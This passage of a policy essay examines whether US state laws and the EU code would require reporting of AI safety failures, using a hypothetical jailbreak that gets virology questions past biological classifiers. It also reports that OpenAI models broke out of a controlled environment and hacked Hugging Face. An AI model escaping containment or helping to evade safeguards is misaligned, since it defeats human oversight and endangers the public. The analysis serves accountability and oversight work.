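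The code's shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies have five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health.

The two state laws also require companies to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The EU code lets companies publish summaries without sensitive details but has them send the fuller report to the AI Office.

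The Frontier Model Forum objects to reporting deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. The state laws mostly avoid this problem. They require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Even 72 hours should be enough to provide this information, and the company can amend the report later.

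### A failed safeguard with no victims

Suppose Company A discovers that a certain way of phrasing virology questions gets them past its biological classifier. It warns the other five members through the Forum's channel, and three confirm that their models have the same flaw. All four search their records and find no sign that anyone has used it to cause harm. Several companies now know that a defence against biological misuse can be bypassed, which raises the question of whether any of them must tell an authority.

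In California, a company probably would not have to report this case. Nobody has stolen a model, lost control of one or suffered harm. The only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm is deception by the model, and here a person would be deceiving the model. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, the definition would exclude even a user who had obtained expert help with a weapon but had not yet hurt anyone. A company that discovered such a user would have good reason to call the police, but SB 53's incident rules would not require it to.

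Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A flaw that outside customers could exploit would not usually belong in these summaries.

SB 53 could still have indirect effects. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Once Company A's warning arrives, the other companies can no longer honestly say that their biological safeguards reliably block dangerous questions. But they can stay silent, because the law does not expressly require them to correct an earlier statement that they believed at the time. SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks. If one of the four had promised in its framework to tell the government about this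 kind of failure, it would have to do so.

New York's law would lead to the same result on incident reporting once it takes effect, because its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's.

The EU's rules are more likely to cover this case. It does not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires an actual harm such as a death, serious damage to health or an infringement of fundamental rights. But companies that signed the code must update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. The code gives near misses involving the same or a similar model as one possible reason. A biological safeguard that fails on four companies' models could well qualify, and the AI Office would then receive the updated report. However, each company judges its own justification,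 and one that fixed the flaw in two days might conclude that its justification had not been materially undermined. The code also sets no fixed deadline for completing the update.

All of these duties cover only a company's own models, so Company A does not have to report the flaw in Company B's model. The Forum has no duty to report anything because it does not develop models. Each company could therefore comply with the law without any authority learning that the same safeguard had failed at four of them. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites both developers and the public to submit confidential reports, but outsiders cannot report a flaw they don't know about.

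California's reporting threshold has already proved too high in one case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

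California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). Holtzclaw (2026) reported in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that he sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards. OpenAI had no duty to report the hack under SB 53, so the state could act only because the hack had become public. In the case of the failed biological safeguard, officials would not know there was anything to investigate.

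### The criticism of a private channel

Critics can say that the channel lets the companies share knowledge of a danger to the public without the public or its regulators learning of it. For months, the companies could keep selling access to models with a known biological weakness. Governments deciding whether to restrict those models, and hospitals deciding how much to spend on preparing for an outbreak, would have worse information than the companies' safety staff.

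Private warnings may also weaken a company's incentive to fix a flaw. A company whose safeguard alone is flawed risks losing customers and being singled out by regulators if the flaw becomes known. If it learns privately that its main rivals have the same flaw, it has less reason to fear the comparison and may delay the repair until its next model.

The Frontier Model Forum is not independent of the companies either. According to its annual report, its board consists of six executives, one from each member company, and four of them work in policy or public affairs. If the Forum's staff wanted to tell a regulator that a member was ignoring warnings, they would answer to executives whose companies all benefit from confidentiality.

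The Forum also depends on its members for money. It reported operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit". Its report does not include how much each company paid. If the six companies had supplied all of the 2025 revenue in equal shares, losing one would have cost the Forum $500,000 a year. That could make its staff reluctant to confront a member, even if nobody threatened to leave.

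Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company sent a warning or whether the recipients ignored it. Suppose someone uses the virology jailbreak in an attack a year later. Company B could say it had acted promptly on everything it received, and Company A could say it had warned everyone. A court could demand the records, if the companies had kept them, but by then the warning would have failed to prevent the attack. The Forum has published too little about its exchanges for anyone to check either account before then.

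This criticism is about what the companies could do under the arrangement. There is no public evidence that they have jointly concealed a serious biological danger, but if they had, the public probably would not have evidence of it.

### The case for confidentiality

The companies' best reply is that without confidentiality they would share fewer warnings, leaving less to hold anyone accountable for. Suppose they find 20 serious flaws a year and share 18 when sharing has no legal consequences. If a new law made them report every flaw they shared to the regulator, they might share only eight. The regulator would learn about eight flaws instead of none, but rivals would lose ten warnings, and only they can fix their own models.

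This is a good argument against requiring companies to report flaws only when they share them, but a weaker one against requiring them to report every flaw they discover. If the law required companies to report all 20 flaws whether or not they shared them, a company could not avoid reporting them to the regulator by not telling its rivals about them. It might instead avoid looking for flaws, so the law would also have to require a minimum amount of testing.

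Disclosure could also spread dangerous knowledge, but the risk depends on who receives the information. Telling a few government biosecurity specialists that a jailbreak exists, without including the prompt, adds much less risk than publishing the prompt. The companies already trust designated staff at five rival firms with such material, so they would struggle to argue that no official could handle it safely.

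They could more reasonably doubt whether a particular agency was ready. New York's governor announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An exemption from public-records requests would not protect the office's files from hackers. The Frontier Model Forum also warned that requiring reports does not give the recipient the capacity to act on them. These are reasons to build up the office before sending it sensitive biological details, but they do not justify leaving it uninformed indefinitely.

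### The nuclear industry's private reviewer

The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites nuclear energy and aviation as industries that have dealt with similar problems. American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. All operators of US commercial nuclear plants belong to INPO and fund it. Teams of INPO staff and experts from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years.

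INPO does not publish the grades, but it discusses plants' performance at private meetings of chief executives, who do not like to look bad in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can also cost a company money. INPO also circulates warnings about equipment failures and operating mistakes, which is the part of its work most like the Forum's channel.

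INPO's history supports the companies' claim that confidentiality can encourage candour. Plants let competitors' staff examine their mistakes partly because the findings stay private. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material to the public.

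But INPO's secrecy covers only part of what the industry knows. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants can read INPO's evaluations there. Plant operators must also tell the NRC about many dangerous conditions, even if nobody was hurt. If an operator finds a fault that could have stopped an emergency cooling system from working, it generally has to notify the NRC within eight hours and send a written report within 60 days. The NRC normally publishes these reports. The failed biological safeguard is similar, since a barrier against disaster did not work and luck or timing prevented harm, but no comparable US rule applies to it.

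INPO also needed the regulator's power. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not change. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's private criticism then carried more weight, and the company's top executives left the following year.

A regulator doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both missed the damage.

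The Forum is weaker than INPO in almost every way that matters for accountability. It passes on information but is not known to inspect its members, grade them or influence their insurance costs, and its membership does not include every leading developer. AI companies also compete more directly than most nuclear operators did in 1979, when many sold electricity in separate regions. INPO's success is therefore evidence for confidentiality backed by inspection and a strong regulator, but offers little evidence of how well confidentiality works without them.

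### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided an accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it passes on the lessons and adds reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional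 violations if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Publishing reports need not stop people from reporting candidly, provided that it does not expose who made them. NASA can safely publish an aviation safety report once it has removed the names, because a description of a confusing runway does not help anyone crash a plane. But a biological report may be dangerous even without names, because of its technical content. Its source would also be harder to hide among six companies than among hundreds of thousands of aviation workers.

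Aviation, like nuclear power, has compulsory reporting alongside the confidential system. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, of certain serious events such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. An AI version could require developers to report any confirmed failure of a biological safeguard on a released model if the failure gives users expert-level help and also affects another company's model. Companies would still handle weaker jailbreaks and early suspicions through the voluntary channel. This definition would be narrow enough to answer the Forum's concern that vague rules produce floods of useless reports.

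*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It examines design choices including near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels, and whether the agency that receives reports should also be a regulator. NASA's role in aviation, where it receives pilots' safety reports but does not regulate them, suggests that a non-regulator should receive early warnings. The closest US equivalent for AI is probably CAISI, which tests models but does not regulate them. However, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so developers may trust CAISI's independence less than pilots trust NASA's.

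### Publishing numbers and releasing details later

The easiest remedy would be for the Forum to publish how many warnings its members exchanged each year and how quickly the recipients fixed the flaws. Averages alone could hide a long delay. Suppose six companies take 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 90 days to fix the same biological jailbreak. The median is 4.5 days and the mean is about 18 days, but an attacker could have used one of the models for three months. The Forum could reveal such delays without naming the companies by also publishing the slowest time or the number of flaws still open after 30 days.

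Companies could improve such figures without improving safety. They could send trivial warnings to raise the count, or declare a flaw fixed after blocking only the exact wording in the report. The Forum would need common rules on what counts as a warning and as a fix, and someone independent to check a sample. In a year with only one or two biological warnings, it might also have to combine the biology figures with those for other subjects or other years, to avoid drawing attention to a particular weakness.

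The Forum could reveal more by publishing a summary once every member had fixed a jailbreak and an agreed period had passed. The summary would give the dates on which each company received the warning and acted on it, and outsiders could compare those dates with what the company was saying about its safeguards at the time. This would work for many jailbreaks but not for a lasting discovery about how a model helps someone make a pathogen. It would also be unsafe for a jailbreak that still worked on models anyone can download.

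### Access for regulators

A regulator could learn what members share without receiving copies. Under an arrangement like the one between INPO and the NRC, designated officials could read the Forum's warnings on its premises and take away only notes they had checked for biological hazards. A law could also prevent them from using a warning to punish the company that sent it, as aviation rules do for pilots, unless the company had concealed the danger or refused to fix it. Without such a limit, members would have good reason to leave the most embarrassing facts out of their warnings.

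Regulator access would fit the reasoning behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The law was meant to produce evidence such as the failure of a biological safeguard at several companies, yet under the current definition, companies can share that evidence with their competitors and not with the state.

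California may change this. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law, and whether they would cover a safeguard failure that harmed no one depends on how lawmakers define an incident.

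On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials notice when companies had reported similar problems in different states, but it would not give them information that the companies had shared only with each other.

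### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person willing to tell an authority about an ignored warning. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

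SB 53 forbids a developer from making a contract that prevents these disclosures. So the confidentiality clauses in the 2025 agreement, whose terms are secret, probably could not stop a protected employee from telling the attorney general that the employer had left a biological jailbreak unfixed for months. This is the clearest existing way for information from the channel to reach a regulator against a member's wishes.

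The law's whistleblower protections are narrow. An engineer at Company A who learns that Company B is ignoring a warning may not qualify, because the law refers to dangers from the employer's own activities. The Forum's staff may know more than anyone about which members respond slowly, but they would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws because the Forum is not a frontier developer. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists, which makes sense for hazardous biological details but less sense for the fact that a company is ignoring a warning.

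*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of employees it protects. This matters because the law provides few other ways to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's law has a registration programme for developers but lacks California's whistleblower rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

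### Assessors, auditors and a planned standards body

Several new arrangements give outsiders more access to AI companies, but none is publicly known to include the right to inspect the Forum's channel. The last column of the table is therefore an interpretation.

| Arrangement | Companies | Would it see the shared material? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded METR staff | Anthropic | Perhaps warnings that Anthropic sent, and rivals' warnings only if the 2025 agreement allows it |
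| Four embedded assessors | OpenAI | Only if the material falls within an assessor's agreed scope and the agreement allows it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unknown, since the standards for internal controls are not due until January 2027 |
| Auditors on California's new registry | Companies whose systems they assess | Not automatically |
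| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | No such role is known |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the assessors' reports but can require narrow redactions. The assessors might notice that a biological classifier had failed, or that staff had left a warning unanswered. But a warning from Google would be Google's confidential information, and Anthropic might have no right to show it to the assessors.

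OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside two members of the Forum, so its staff could in principle see one company send a warning and the other receive it. They would probably need both companies' permission to compare the records. If the Forum wanted an independent check on its channel, it could start by giving one assessor that permission and letting it publish the response times.

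The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Four of these companies belong to the Forum, but the channel's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the six. The auditors therefore could not check how Amazon and Microsoft had responded to warnings, even if they could read every warning at the companies that hired them.

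Auditing companies one at a time can also miss warnings that were never shared. Company B's auditor can examine how quickly Company B acted on the warnings in its files, but may not discover that Company A found a flaw and didn't report it. Only someone with access to several companies' test results and to the channel itself could find out what members were withholding.

California's governor has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could make it easier to find a credible auditor for the Forum, but they cover assessments of AI systems and models, not of an industry body's communications.

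The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would probably have the most influence over future reporting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. It could require its members to report biological near misses that the state laws leave out, but those reports might go to another private body rather than the government.

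The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Stan reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The new authority's enforcement powers also remain unsettled. Without government oversight or the power to punish members, it would have much the same weakness as the Forum. A company could still ignore a warning about a biological safeguard, and only its competitors and an organisation they had helped to create would know.
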